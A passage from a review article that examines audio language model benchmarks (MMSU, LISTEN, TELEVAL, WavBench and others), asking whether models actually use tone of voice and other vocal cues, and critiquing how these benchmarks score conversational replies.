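| GPT-4o (GPT-4o Audio Preview for audio) | 27.3 | 28.6 | 14.9 | 23.9 |
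| GPT-5 | – | 51.2 | – | 35.8 |

On the 385 conversations, working from transcripts lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by about six points and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by four. GPT-5 with transcripts scored higher than every end-to-end system except Gemini 3 Pro. Most of Audio MultiChallenge seems close to text-sufficient by Billa's definition, because Whisper's transcript usually keeps both "four yuccas" and the correction "no six".

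On the 67 remaining conversations, the Gemini models did do better with audio. Gemini 3 Pro passed 33 from the audio and 23 from the transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did better from the audio, even though some of the conversations were included because it had failed them. Contributors also tried to make GPT-4o Audio Preview fail, which may partly explain why it did worse than GPT-4o.

Even so, a model with only a transcript passed about a third of the tasks that are supposed to depend on sound. Gosai and colleagues suggest that models that reason well infer some cues from the surrounding dialogue. In the last turn of the drugstore conversation, the user says she has washed her face and combed her hair and is about to go to bed, so a reader who never heard the buzzing could reasonably guess a toothbrush. The audio-cue tasks also combine tones of voice with background noises such as rain, so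 their pass rate doesn't separately measure how well a system recognizes tone of voice.

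## Controlled tests of what a model hears in a voice

In Audio MultiChallenge, models could probably infer some of the cues they were supposed to hear from the surrounding dialogue. A controlled test prevents this by using the same words in different voices. In one widely used set of recordings, actors say "Kids are talking by the door" in several moods, and a reply that suits the cheerful version would probably be wrong for the angry one.

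Suppose a test pairs two recordings of the same sentence, and the right answer for each is wrong for the other. A system that has only the words cannot tell the recordings apart, so it will average 50% however well it reasons. A reliably higher score means something in the voice affected the answer. A score of 50% is harder to interpret, because the model may have missed the difference between the voices or detected it without using it.

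Researchers can test for a cue in a voice by having the model name it, for example by picking "angry" from a list, or by letting the model reply as it would in a conversation and checking whether the reply suits the speaker. Only the second method would catch the fault in an example from *ParaBridge* (2026), where a model answered a sentence from the EchoMind benchmark with the same sort of generic reply whether the speaker sounded sad or happy. A modified version of the model offered the sad speaker emotional support and gave the happy one a lighter, welcoming reply.

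### Early tests with written replies

*SD-Eval* (Ao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 7,303 recordings from eight public collections and some synthetic speech. Separate parts vary the speaker's emotion, accent, age group (adult or child) and background sound. The system writes a reply, and a text judge scores it from 1 to 10 for quality and for how well it takes the cue into account. If an eight-year-old asks what artificial intelligence is, a good reply might describe a smart robot in the computer. If someone asks whether it is safe to go outside while thunder sounds in the background, a good reply advises staying in.

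For the emotion part, Ao, Wang and colleagues chose collections that repeat the same sentences in different moods. They also used a program to classify the text as positive or negative, and dropped recordings in which the words and the voice conveyed the same sentiment. The other parts have weaker controls. For instance, the sample British speaker calls the weather "rather dreadful", which would also suggest a British speaker to someone reading only the transcript.

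The study compared three systems built on the same 7-billion-parameter language model: a pipeline, a speech model, and a text model that received the correct transcript with a label such as "Emotion: Happy". The table gives the average score from GPT-4o, then the average from human raters, who scored a sample of 50 recordings per part.

| Part | Pipeline | Speech model | Text model with correct label |
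|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 4.47 / 5.05 | 5.30 / 6.31 | 6.74 / 7.29 |
| Accent | 6.62 / 6.71 | 7.85 / 7.95 | 8.02 / 8.30 |
| Age | 4.47 / 6.51 | 7.95 / 7.11 | 8.25 / 7.44 |
| Background sound | 5.66 / 6.62 | 5.82 / 7.11 | 7.40 / 8.13 |

The speech model beat the pipeline on every part, which fits the idea that it used the sound. But the large gap on age is doubtful. GPT-4o gave the pipeline 4.47 on age, exactly the score it gave the pipeline on emotion, while three other text judges gave it between 6.46 and 7.22 on age, close to the human raters' 6.51. The 4.47 for age may be a copying error.

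The speech model's advantage doesn't depend on its design. When Ao, Wang and colleagues added an emotion-recognition program to the pipeline and passed its label to GPT-4o along with the transcript, GPT-4o's score on the emotion part rose from 4.47 to 6.13, above the speech model's 5.30.

*VoxDialogue* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 12 attributes, including volume, speed, emphasis, sound quality and laughter. It used about 4,500 synthetic conversations, most with six turns. GPT-4 graded the last reply in each conversation from 1 to 5, and a reply had to reflect the attribute to get a 3 or higher.

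FunAudioLLM, a system based on speech recognition, scored higher than the speech model Qwen2-Audio on age (4.32 against 3.46), gender (4.39 against 4.18) and emotion (4.09 against 3.73). It scored much lower on volume (1.82 against 3.06), speed (1.92 against 3.29) and sound quality (1.79 against 2.98). Cheng and colleagues explain that a system can infer age, gender and emotion from context. Those parts are therefore poor tests of listening, since someone who only read the conversation could do well on them. Qwen2-Audio may also have lost points because it handled long conversations badly.

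Some of the replies that VoxDialogue rewards are debatable. When a customer orders quickly, the assistant is expected to say it didn't catch everything, although a system that understood the order has no reason to say so. When a customer has a man's voice, the expected reply is "Certainly, Sir!", and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the risk of rewarding stereotypes.

### MMSU and its 47 tasks

*MMSU* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead tests models with 5,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, divided into 47 tasks. Of these tasks, 24 test perception, such as identifying an accent, a stressed word or a cough, and 23 test reasoning, such as detecting sarcasm or explaining a pun. Most of the audio comes from real recordings, and professional voice actors supplied many of the examples of stress, pauses and intonation.

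The table gives accuracy in percent. "Vocal cues" covers the perception questions about speakers' traits and speaking style, and "meaning" covers the reasoning questions that depend mainly on what was said.

| | Overall | Perception | Vocal cues | Reasoning | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human listeners | 89.7 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 86.8 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.7 | 46.1 | 31.2 | 76.2 | 79.5 |
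| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 60.6 | 42.5 | 39.4 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 56.4 | 39.7 | 21.4 | 72.0 | 80.8 |
| Random guessing | 25.4 | 24.9 | 26.1 | 25.0 | 23.8 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest of 22 models. These scores date from 2025 and don't include newer systems such as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human figure comes from 15 students who answered a sample of 1,000 questions. Wang and colleagues describe it in one place as the students' average and in another as the best student's score.

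Perception was easier than reasoning for the students but much harder for the models. Qwen2.5-Omni outscored the students on questions about meaning but scored only 13 points above chance on vocal cues, so an overall score of 60% is a poor measure of whether a model can hear how someone speaks. GPT-4o Audio scored below chance on vocal cues partly because it declined to answer questions about the speaker, such as their gender.

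Wang and colleagues also added noise to the recordings and found only small drops in accuracy, which they take as a sign that the models use the audio. But accuracy would also drop little for a model that relied on the written question and its options. Hsu and colleagues tested this more directly by giving models some of the reasoning tasks as text alone. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 100% to 22.7% on choosing a continuation for what the speaker said, and from 97.0% to 26.7% on words that sound alike. Formatting caused part of the drop, because the scoring program could not read 257 of the model's 2,420 answers to text questions.

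The scores near chance suggest that the text versions left out what the speaker said, since a model with a good transcript should be able to continue a story. The comparison therefore shows that Qwen2.5-Omni used the recordings, but the words in them may be what helped.

### LISTEN: words against tone

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, by Jingyi Chen, Zhimeng Guo and colleagues, tests what happens when the words and the tone disagree. Their benchmark, LISTEN, has 7,939 multiple-choice questions about a speaker's emotion, in four conditions:

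- **Neutral words** (3,428 questions): an actor says something like "It's eleven o'clock" in an emotional voice.
- **Matching** (3,155): the words and the voice express the same emotion.
- **Conflicting** (381): the two disagree, as in sarcastic lines from television.
- **No words** (975): the recording contains only sounds such as laughter or a sigh.

In the first three conditions, models answered from the transcript alone, the recording alone, or both. The right answer depends on the input. For example, the right answer for a furious "It's eleven o'clock" is "neutral" if the model gets only the transcript and "anger" if it gets the recording.

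The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the six models (one of the six took only text). The last column shows the score for always choosing the most common answer.

| Condition and input | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen3-Omni | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, transcript | 96.6 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 100 |
| Neutral words, recording | 34.9 | 34.0 | 29.3 | 16.9 |
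| Neutral words, both | 41.7 | 19.8 | 25.3 | 16.9 |
| Matching, transcript | 38.8 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 26.5 |
| Matching, recording | 37.6 | 36.6 | 42.4 | 26.5 |
| Matching, both | 40.2 | 38.6 | 43.1 | 26.5 |
| Conflicting, transcript | 31.8 | 34.0 | 34.6 | 39.0 |
| Conflicting, recording | 36.9 | 38.5 | 37.4 | 39.0 |
| Conflicting, both | 42.6 | 39.1 | 39.1 | 39.0 |
| No words, recording | 15.7 | 22.7 | 21.0 | 32.6 |

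A model can also score points through a habit of giving certain answers. To estimate this, Chen, Guo and colleagues computed the accuracy a model would have if it kept its mix of answers but handed them out at random:

$$E[\text{Acc}] = \sum_i p_i q_i$$

Here $p_i$ is how often the model gives answer $i$, and $q_i$ is how often $i$ is the correct answer. If a model says "neutral" 80% of the time and 15% of the clips are neutral, that habit alone adds 12 points to its score. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on recordings with neutral words, the estimate was 12.8% and the actual score was 34.9%, so the model must have picked up some emotion from the voices.

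The clearest evidence that words can override tone comes from Qwen2.5-Omni. When the spoken words were neutral, its accuracy at identifying emotion was 34.0% from the recording alone and 19.8% when it also received the transcript. The transcript added no information about the emotion, but it apparently made the model more likely to answer "neutral". Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy instead rose by about seven points with the transcript.

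In the conflicting condition, models given the recording often chose "ridicule" or "frustration". Chen, Guo and colleagues interpret this as noticing the sarcasm without identifying the emotion behind it. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored more than a fraction of a point above the baseline of always giving the most common answer. For sounds without words, every model scored below that baseline.

The paper's conclusion that models largely "transcribe" rather than "listen" fits the neutral-word results best. The other results call for more caution, because no model scored above 43.1% even in the matching condition, where words and voice agree. Some of the labels may be hard for anyone to recover from a clip of a few seconds, and the main results include no human score that would settle this.

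Accuracy also doesn't directly show which source a model followed, because a wrong answer may match neither the words nor the tone. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) measured which source models followed on 3,594 similar items. In some, the transcript claims that the speaker is male while the voice is female. Across the models compared, answers followed the text in 78% of the conflicts, and in 86% when sarcasm is excluded.

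The models had often encoded information about the voice. In Qwen2-Audio, a simple classifier could identify the speaker's gender from the audio encoder with 100% accuracy. When Banerjee and colleagues blocked part of the route by which the false written claim influenced the model's open-ended answers, the share that followed the claim fell from 100% to 38%. They found no such effect in multiple-choice answers, so a test like LISTEN could miss this kind of improvement. However, these conflicts pair the recording with a written claim, which someone talking to a voice assistant doesn't normally supply.

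### TELEVAL: responding to a cough

*TELEVAL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that text instructions and answer options act as a "textual crutch" because they let a model rely less on the audio. Words that reveal the speaker's age or emotion have the same effect. The paper's other main criticism is that many benchmarks reward a model for describing a sound when a person would respond to it. If a user coughs, a model can earn full marks for reporting "sound of coughing", but a friend would ask whether the user was catching a cold.

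TELEVAL has more than 40,000 items, mostly in Chinese, and gives no written instructions for its conversations. In one item, a user asks for the longest river in South America and then coughs. A good reply names the Amazon and suggests water and rest, while a bad one reports that it has detected a cough. In another, an angry user says "You really are thoughtful." A good reply asks what went wrong instead of thanking the user for the compliment.

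Other items use questions that either a child or an elderly person might ask, so the model has to infer the speaker's age from the voice. In the dialect items, the user chats in one of five regional varieties, such as Sichuanese or Cantonese, and the model should answer in the same one without being told to. In one set of emotional items, the words give some indication of the emotion, while in the other set only the voice does.

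GPT-4o grades the text of each reply from 0 to 5 three times, and the benchmark squares the average:

$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\left(\frac{s}{5}\right)^2$$

$S$ is the set of average grades $s$, one for each reply. A reply with an average grade of 3 contributes 36 points rather than 60, so scores on this scale look lower than the underlying grades. The table gives results for five of the 12 models.

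| Model | Emotion, voice only | Emotion, words help | Age | Dialect | Coughs, laughter and similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 18.9 | 43.5 | 17.7 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 34.2 | 50.1 | 42.5 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 25.4 | 53.3 | 26.4 | 32.8 | 2.5 |
| Kimi-Audio | 40.3 | 59.6 | 22.8 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| StepAudio2-mini | 7.8 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 40.1 | 2.0 |

All 12 models did worse when the emotion was only in the voice. Most replied to dialect speakers in standard Mandarin, even when they understood what was said. On coughs and similar sounds, Kimi-Audio scored 9.2, which corresponds to a typical grade of about 1.5 out of 5, and GPT-4o Audio scored 2.5, or about 0.8 out of 5. Li, Chen and colleagues found that models such as Kimi-Audio often recognized the cough but described it instead of responding with concern. They call this the "Caption Trap" and suspect it comes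 from training models to label sounds.

Squaring the grades can't explain scores this low, but the test assumes a particular idea of good manners. Some people who ask about a river would rather not get health advice, and some Sichuanese speakers might find an imitation of their dialect patronizing. Li, Chen and colleagues also don't report how closely GPT-4o's grades match those of human raters.

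A model can reply poorly for reasons other than missing a vocal cue. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) includes 190 Chinese items in which the model must adapt to a situation, and Gemini Audio failed 67 of them. A manual review attributed 29 of these failures (43.3%) to overlooking vocal cues. In the others, the model failed to play its role, misunderstood what the user wanted or gave a stock reply.

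### Noticing a cue without using it

Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, made four synthetic recordings of each of 353 tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and science questions. The recordings cover every combination of neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated voice. Using the same recordings, they asked eight models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, to solve each task and, in a separate request, to judge whether the voice was neutral or frustrated while ignoring the words.

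The frustrated voice had no detectable effect on accuracy for seven of the eight models. Luo and colleagues point out that this is no evidence of robustness if the models never detected the frustration, and with neutral wording no model labeled more than 3.1% of the frustrated voices as frustrated. With frustrated wording in a neutral voice, the models answered "frustrated" for 40% to 75% of the recordings. They had been instructed to judge only the voice, but they inferred the label from the words. Their accuracy on the tasks hardly changed, even though in this case they did detect frustration.

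Luo and colleagues then looked for traces of the frustrated voice inside the two open models. Using a middle layer of the audio encoder, a classifier could tell which of two recordings had the frustrated voice 67% of the time for Qwen2.5-Omni and 69% for MiMo-Audio, compared with 50% for guessing. At the point where the model produces its answer, accuracy fell to 61% and 54%. The signal was weak in the encoder and mostly faded before it could affect the reply.

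*VocalGrad* (Ryu and Yanaka, 2026) left emotion out of the test. It changed one property of a short recording, such as pitch, volume, speed or background noise, while keeping the words the same, and had models say whether that property increased or decreased over time. Human listeners were right 94.4% of the time, while the best of five models, Kimi-Audio, was right 51.8% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash also stayed near 50%. With plain tones instead of speech, the best result on any property was 64.2%, so the words were not the only obstacle.

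Ryu and Yanaka also found that some models still carried information about volume and noise in their last layers but didn't use it in their answers, whereas information about some other properties faded before reaching them.

### Clues in the words and overacted voices

Holding the words fixed doesn't remove every shortcut. An earlier turn in a conversation can reveal the speaker's mood, and the options in a multiple-choice test may make one answer likelier than the others. The simplest check is to run the test on a transcript, as LISTEN does, or to include a pipeline, as VoxDialogue does. If a model can score well from the transcript alone, as with Billa's television clips, the test isn't measuring hearing.

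*Towards Fine-Grained Multi-Dimensional Speech Understanding* (2026) presents a benchmark of more than 20,000 items in two languages, covering 14 properties from pitch and rhythm to background sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote varied questions with several closely related options, so that a model can't simply pick the only plausible one. This makes guessing harder, but a transcript-only score is still needed to show how much guessing remains.

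Exaggerated emotion is another shortcut, because actors and speech synthesis programs can produce anger far more obvious than the irritation of someone whose printer won't work. Luo and colleagues tested for this by adding recordings of actors speaking neutral sentences in a strongly angry voice. Seven of the eight models labeled between 73% and 100% of these as frustrated. A benchmark that used only such recordings would overstate how well the models detect frustration, because they missed almost all of the milder kind.

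The test would also be unfair if the frustration were too subtle for people to hear. To check this, Luo and colleagues played 15-second excerpts to ten listeners, who labeled 56% of the frustrated voices and 25% of the neutral ones as frustrated, for an accuracy of 65.3%. The eight models scored between 48% and 50% on the same excerpts. The listeners could hear the difference, but not reliably, so a model could miss some of these voices and still do as well as people.

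Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) found a similar limit in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* In their test, a listener hears a sentence in one of two synthetic emotions and chooses the better of two replies. Most of the eight human participants chose correctly between 54% and 72% of the time (guessing gives 50%). One participant, who was also an author of the paper, scored 100%. Miller and colleagues also test separately whether a model can identify the emotion and whether it can choose the right reply when told the emotion in writing. These tests can show whether a wrong choice comes from misidentifying the emotion, not knowing which reply suits it, or failing to combine the two skills.

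Tests on real speech are another check on results from synthetic emotional speech. *EmoS* (2026) has one test set of about 4,000 synthetic dialogue samples and another of 531 pairs taken from YouTube videos, where people speak spontaneously and the sound is less clean. A model that does well only on the first set has probably learned how a synthesis program imitates emotions such as sadness.

Naming an emotion from one short clip may also be an unnecessarily hard test of hearing. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) found that models are better at comparing emotional states than at naming an emotion from a single utterance. But having a second recording for comparison doesn't always help. When Luo and colleagues played Gemini 3.8 Flash the neutral and frustrated versions of a question together, it picked out the frustrated one 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

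## WavBench: reasoning, conversational wording and tone in one test

Benchmarks such as MMSU and LISTEN test what a model hears, while VERA and Big Bench Audio test how well it reasons. WavBench, which Li and colleagues released in February 2026, tests both. It also grades whether the wording of an answer suits a listener, which few benchmarks do. It has 17,577 items, totaling 76.5 hours of audio. The Basic set (4,486 items) contains everyday questions, and the Pro set (3,176) contains harder ones, many needing several steps of reasoning. The Acoustic set (9,915) covers vocal cues and background sounds.

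### Rewriting text for the ear

Li and colleagues took the Basic and Pro questions from 15 text datasets in seven domains: code, creative writing, instruction following, logic, mathematics, general questions and safety. They put every GPQA question in Pro because GPQA is hard throughout, and had GPT-4.1 sort the mathematics and safety questions one by one. About 35% of Pro comes from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a harder successor to the test Big Bench Audio is based on.

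Alibaba's language model Qwen3-Max discarded questions that contained long blocks of code. It rewrote the rest as things a person might say in one of about 1,000 settings, such as a classroom or a coffee shop.

The reference answers also had to become full spoken replies instead of bare labels. For mathematics, they describe formulas in words, one step at a time, so the quadratic formula might start with "square b, then take away four times a times c". For code, they explain the method without the syntax. An answer about finding duplicates in a list might say to go through it once and keep a note of everything you've already seen. Multiple-choice options become ordinary sentences. WavBench leaves out tasks that depend on a visual format, such as filling in a table.

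A high score on code therefore means that a model can explain a program aloud, which is a reasonable thing to ask of a voice assistant. The score doesn't show that the model could write the program.

Five annotators checked 11,000 items for wrong formulas, faulty logic and leftover formatting. The speech synthesis program IndexTTS2 then produced the audio in cloned voices, and Li and colleagues discarded any recording that Whisper transcribed with a word error rate above 5%. This removes badly synthesized speech, but it also means that a pipeline using Whisper would lose almost nothing on these questions. A transcript is nearly enough to answer the Basic and Pro questions, and they go beyond a test like VERA in how they grade the answer.

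### Four marks of a conversational answer

Li and colleagues list four features of a good colloquial reply. It uses everyday words and spoken markers such as "well" or "so". Its sentences are short and simple, and may leave words out as speakers do. It builds rapport through rhetorical questions, confirmations and suggestions. Its emotion fits the situation. They contrast the stiff "The answer is correct based on the calculation" with the natural "You got it! The calculation is spot on".

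Gemini 3 Pro Preview grades each reply 1, 3 or 5, so the results depend on how consistently it applies those grades. A reply gets 1 if it fails the task, for example by giving a wrong answer, ignoring an instruction or complying with a harmful request. A correct but stiff reply gets 3, and a correct and natural one gets 5.

Under the prompt for grading code answers, only replies that meet all four criteria get a 5. A short, clear explanation with no rhetorical question or confirmation could therefore get the same 3 as one that recites a bulleted list. "Trendy language" also counts in a reply's favor, though some listeners would find it grating in an explanation of a sorting algorithm.

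The first three criteria concern wording, so a judge could apply them to a transcript. They still measure something an ordinary text benchmark misses, because an answer that reads well on a screen may be hard to follow by ear.

### Correctness and style in one number

Suppose one system solves every problem but always sounds like a manual, so it gets all 3s. Another is wrong half the time and both correct and charming the other half, so it gets an even mix of 1s and 5s. Both average 3, although a student who wanted help with homework would be much better off with the first.

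Li and colleagues report scores that look like percentages but seem to be average grades multiplied by 20. Every domain score for GPT-4o Audio and Step-Audio-2-mini is a multiple of 0.2, which is what you would get by rounding an average grade to two decimal places and multiplying it by 20. No model has a domain score below 20. If the scores are calculated this way, a model that failed every task would score 20, and one that always gave correct but stiff answers would score 60.

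Let $c$ be the share of replies that are correct, and $s$ the share of those correct replies that are also natural. Then

$$\text{score} = 20\,\big[(1-c) + 3c(1-s) + 5cs\big] = 20 + 40\,c\,(1+s)$$

GPT-4o Audio's score of 58.23 on Pro gives $c(1+s) \approx 0.96$. The model may have answered 96% of the tasks correctly and never sounded natural, answered 48% correctly and always sounded natural, or anything in between. Reporting $c$ and $s$ separately would remove the ambiguity, and both can be calculated from the existing grades.

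The same problem affects SpokenElyza, a set of 34 Japanese questions. *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted them from a text benchmark, and a native speaker listened to each reference answer and corrected it where necessary. Answers with errors score 1 or 2 on its five-point scale, correct answers in a written style score 3, and answers that suit speech score 4 or 5.

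When the researchers told their model to answer in a spoken style, its average answer shrank from 326 words to 66, and the share of unpronounceable characters fell from 13.5% to 3.7%. The average grade barely changed, from 2.91 to 2.94. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the instruction alone may cut answers too short. Lost content could have canceled out the better style, but we can't tell from the average grade alone. Combining the instruction with training on pairs of better and worse spoken answers raised the grade to 3.44.

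### GPT-4o Audio's lead on Basic and Pro

Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o Audio and four open models, all older than reasoning voice models such as GPT-Realtime-2. GPT-4o Audio scored highest in all seven domains of both sets. The table gives the paper's reported averages, followed by the plain mean of the seven domain scores.

| Model | Pro, reported | Pro, plain mean | Basic, reported | Basic, plain mean |
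|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 58.23 | 58.23 | 68.80 | 68.86 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 39.53 | 44.83 | 55.80 | 55.49 |
| MiMo-Audio | 32.02 | 37.00 | 49.57 | 45.93 |
| Kimi-Audio | 30.79 | 34.86 | 49.23 | 46.65 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 30.40 | 33.91 | 48.50 | 44.11 |

GPT-4o Audio's reported averages almost exactly match the unweighted means of its domain scores. The open models' averages don't, probably because they give more weight to domains with more questions. Logic puzzles seem to make up about two-fifths of Pro, and the open models did badly on them. GPT-4o Audio also scored lowest on logic, so the same weighting would have lowered its average too.

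In the reported figures, GPT-4o Audio leads Qwen3-Omni by 13.0 points on Basic and 18.7 on Pro. With plain means for both models, the lead is 13.4 points on each set. This weakens one of Li and colleagues' main conclusions, that open models' scores drop more sharply than GPT-4o Audio's when the questions get harder. By plain means, GPT-4o Audio dropped 10.6 points from Basic to Pro and Qwen3-Omni dropped 10.7. The other three models dropped between 8.9 and 11.8.

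Li and colleagues also suggest that the weaker models struggle to turn logic and mathematics into natural speech and resort to mechanical recitation. But the models' scores suggest that the judge considered most of their answers wrong, so their delivery hardly affected the result. Correct answers recited mechanically would earn 60, but Step-Audio-2-mini scored 22.40 on Pro mathematics. By the formula above, it got between 3% and 6% of the questions right. Kimi-Audio's 26.03 on Pro logic corresponds to between 8% and 15%.

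GPT-4o Audio is the only model with an average above 60 on either set. Its 68.80 on Basic is higher than stiff answers alone could score, so at least some of its replies must have met the standard for natural speech.

### Recognizing and producing vocal cues

The Acoustic set covers ten attributes, including emotion, accent and background music. In one part, the user asks about the sound directly, as in "Can you perceive my emotions?", and the model's answer must match the label. In another, the user asks for a certain kind of voice, such as a cheerful tone, and Gemini labels the recording of the reply.

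The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the number of possible labels in brackets. A model that guessed among three evenly distributed labels would score about 33%.

| Attribute | GPT-4o Audio | Qwen3-Omni | Step-Audio-2-mini | Kimi-Audio | MiMo-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion (7) | 85.9 | 92.9 | 75.4 | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| Language (2) | 97.0 | 83.5 | 96.5 | 91.0 | 53.5 |
| Gender (2) | 61.5 | 21.0 | 68.0 | 44.5 | 20.0 |
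| Age (4) | 20.3 | 64.3 | 67.7 | 53.7 | 53.0 |
| Accent (6) | 15.7 | 37.5 | 20.7 | 11.0 | 27.0 |
| Pitch (3) | 23.6 | 32.4 | 34.2 | 23.1 | 24.0 |
| Speed (3) | 48.0 | 46.7 | 44.0 | 54.7 | 48.9 |
| Volume (3) | 41.8 | 33.8 | 50.7 | 38.2 | 31.1 |
| Background sound (5) | 59.3 | 61.7 | 39.5 | 67.9 | 19.8 |
| Music (3) | 33.3 | 22.2 | 77.8 | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Average, recognizing | 48.7 | 49.6 | 57.4 | 52.8 | 41.0 |
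| Average, producing on request | 79.2 | 62.0 | 55.7 | 41.1 | 46.9 |

No model did noticeably better than guessing on pitch. Scores on emotion ranged from 75% to 93%, far above what models scored on the recordings in LISTEN. The recordings probably explain much of the difference. WavBench used a synthesis program instructed to express each emotion, and Li and colleagues discarded clips if the emotion recognizer Emotion2Vec gave the intended emotion a score below 0.5, so only voices with an obvious emotion were likely to remain.

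Qwen3-Omni and MiMo-Audio identified the speaker's gender about 20% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so they probably often gave no usable answer. GPT-4o Audio scored below the guessing rate on age and accent. It declined some questions about the speaker in MMSU and may have done so here too.

The averages give each attribute equal weight, even though some attributes have very few items. Every music score in the table is a multiple of one-ninth, which suggests there were only nine music clips. If so, a single clip moves a model's overall average by more than a point. Without music, Qwen3-Omni would rise from third to second.

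GPT-4o Audio was much better at producing voices than at identifying them. It imitated the requested accent 74.2% of the time but correctly named the speaker's accent only 15.7% of the time. It also had the best production score on eight of the ten attributes. Kimi-Audio produced the requested accent 3.5% of the time. Recognizing a cue and producing one seem to be largely separate skills in these models.

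### Implicit dialogue

The third part of the Acoustic set is the closest to ordinary conversation. The user doesn't mention the sound and the words contain no clue to it, so the model has to notice it and answer in a suitable voice. Some items have one turn, and about three times as many have four. In the four-turn items, the user's mood may change, for example from happy to surprised to sad.

Gemini grades the content of the reply from a transcript and separately grades how well the voice matches the intended emotion or other attribute. Li and colleagues describe the scale as 0 to 10, but their published prompts use 1 to 10.

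| Model | One turn, text | One turn, audio | Four turns, text | Four turns, audio | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.85 | 3.17 | 4.88 | 1.25 | 2.78 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 2.43 | 2.96 | 4.48 | 1.23 | 2.78 |
| Kimi-Audio | 1.84 | 3.21 | 4.57 | 1.08 | 2.67 |
| MiMo-Audio | 2.23 | 2.47 | 4.61 | 1.04 | 2.59 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 1.12 | 3.50 | 4.38 | 1.21 | 2.55 |

The averages differ by less than a quarter of a point, but the scores that make them up vary widely. Every model's text grade rises by two to three points between one turn and four, while its audio grade falls by one and a half to two. Li and colleagues conclude that earlier turns help models stay coherent, but models have trouble keeping a suitable voice through a longer conversation.

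This may be part of the explanation, but the scores are hard to reconcile with the published scale. The prompt for text assigns 4 points to a reply unrelated to the scenario and 2 points to one that is ungrammatical and unclear. On that scale, GPT-4o Audio's 2.43 on single turns would mean it can barely form a sentence, yet it averaged 68.80 on Basic.

The audio grades are even stranger, with every model averaging 1.25 or less on the four-turn items. If 1 was the lowest possible grade, at least three-quarters of the replies must have received it. But a voice that doesn't express the intended emotion at all should get 2, and one that doesn't contradict it should get 6, so even a flat, neutral voice should often have earned a 6. GPT-4o Audio also produced the requested emotion 95.5% of the time when a user asked for it.

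Five quite different models all changed in the same direction by similar amounts, which suggests that the two sets of items differ or that Li and colleagues graded them differently. For example, the four-turn audio scores would drop sharply if the judge compared some replies with the label for a different turn. The single average combines text and audio grades that moved in opposite directions, so it's a poor basis for ranking these models.

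### What listeners ask for

WavBench's criteria for conversational wording are plausible, but several other studies have asked listeners directly what they prefer. Their most consistent finding is that people want shorter answers when listening than when reading.

In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) measured both how much people liked an explanation and how well they used it. More than 500 participants saw or heard a system's answers to factual questions and decided whether to accept each one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned 15 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 15 cents for accepting an incorrect one.

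People judged answers most accurately with a paragraph from Wikipedia when they read the explanation on a screen, but with a single sentence when a synthetic voice read it aloud. The sentence took about 15 seconds to hear, and the paragraph took 30 to 40. In a survey afterwards, 78% of those who heard the paragraph wanted it shorter, while over 85% of those who read it thought its length was right. Some people also accepted wrong answers because of the explanations, so a clear and concise reply can still mislead.

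Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024), in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, had people rate GPT-4's answers to 80 everyday requests. Some read the answers and others only heard them. On a scale from 0 to 2, both groups gave almost the same ratings for correctness, relevance and helpfulness. Listeners gave lower ratings than readers for length (1.44 against 1.70), amount of information (1.59 against 1.72) and ease of understanding (1.77 against 1.84). About 90% of the complaints about length were that the answer was too long.

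The researchers then wrote instructions for the model based partly on advice for radio journalists, such as giving each idea its own sentence and avoiding strings of names and numbers. If an answer has many steps, the model should give the first three to five and ask whether the user is ready for more. With these instructions, GPT-4's average answer fell from 182 words to 37.

Shorter answers aren't always better, though. Cho and colleagues also collected more than 20,000 pairs of answers, had people listen to them and choose between them, and used the choices to train two smaller models. The best version of one, Falcon, gave slightly longer answers than the original (51 words against 45), but they scored much higher on a standard reading-ease formula, which gives higher scores to short sentences and words with few syllables.

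The survey *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) describes an experiment by Trippas and colleagues in which people preferred longer summaries of search results on a screen than in audio. They preferred short audio summaries for questions with a single clear meaning, but had no clear preference when the question was ambiguous.

These findings support WavBench's emphasis on everyday words and short sentences. Cho and colleagues also found that listeners often like a follow-up question, which gives some support to the rapport criterion. But none of WavBench's four criteria directly limits the length of the whole answer, and length was the listeners' main complaint. A model could earn a 5 for a long, chatty explanation in short sentences, and the rhetorical questions that help it earn that score would make the answer longer.

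*EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, grades conciseness separately for each turn. Under its criteria, an agent should use two to four sentences, summarize long lists, and spread several requests over more than one turn. Details that a caller has to write down, such as a confirmation code, never count against the agent. Rewarding brevity alone would penalize an airline agent for reading out a booking reference.

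### The price of speaking simply

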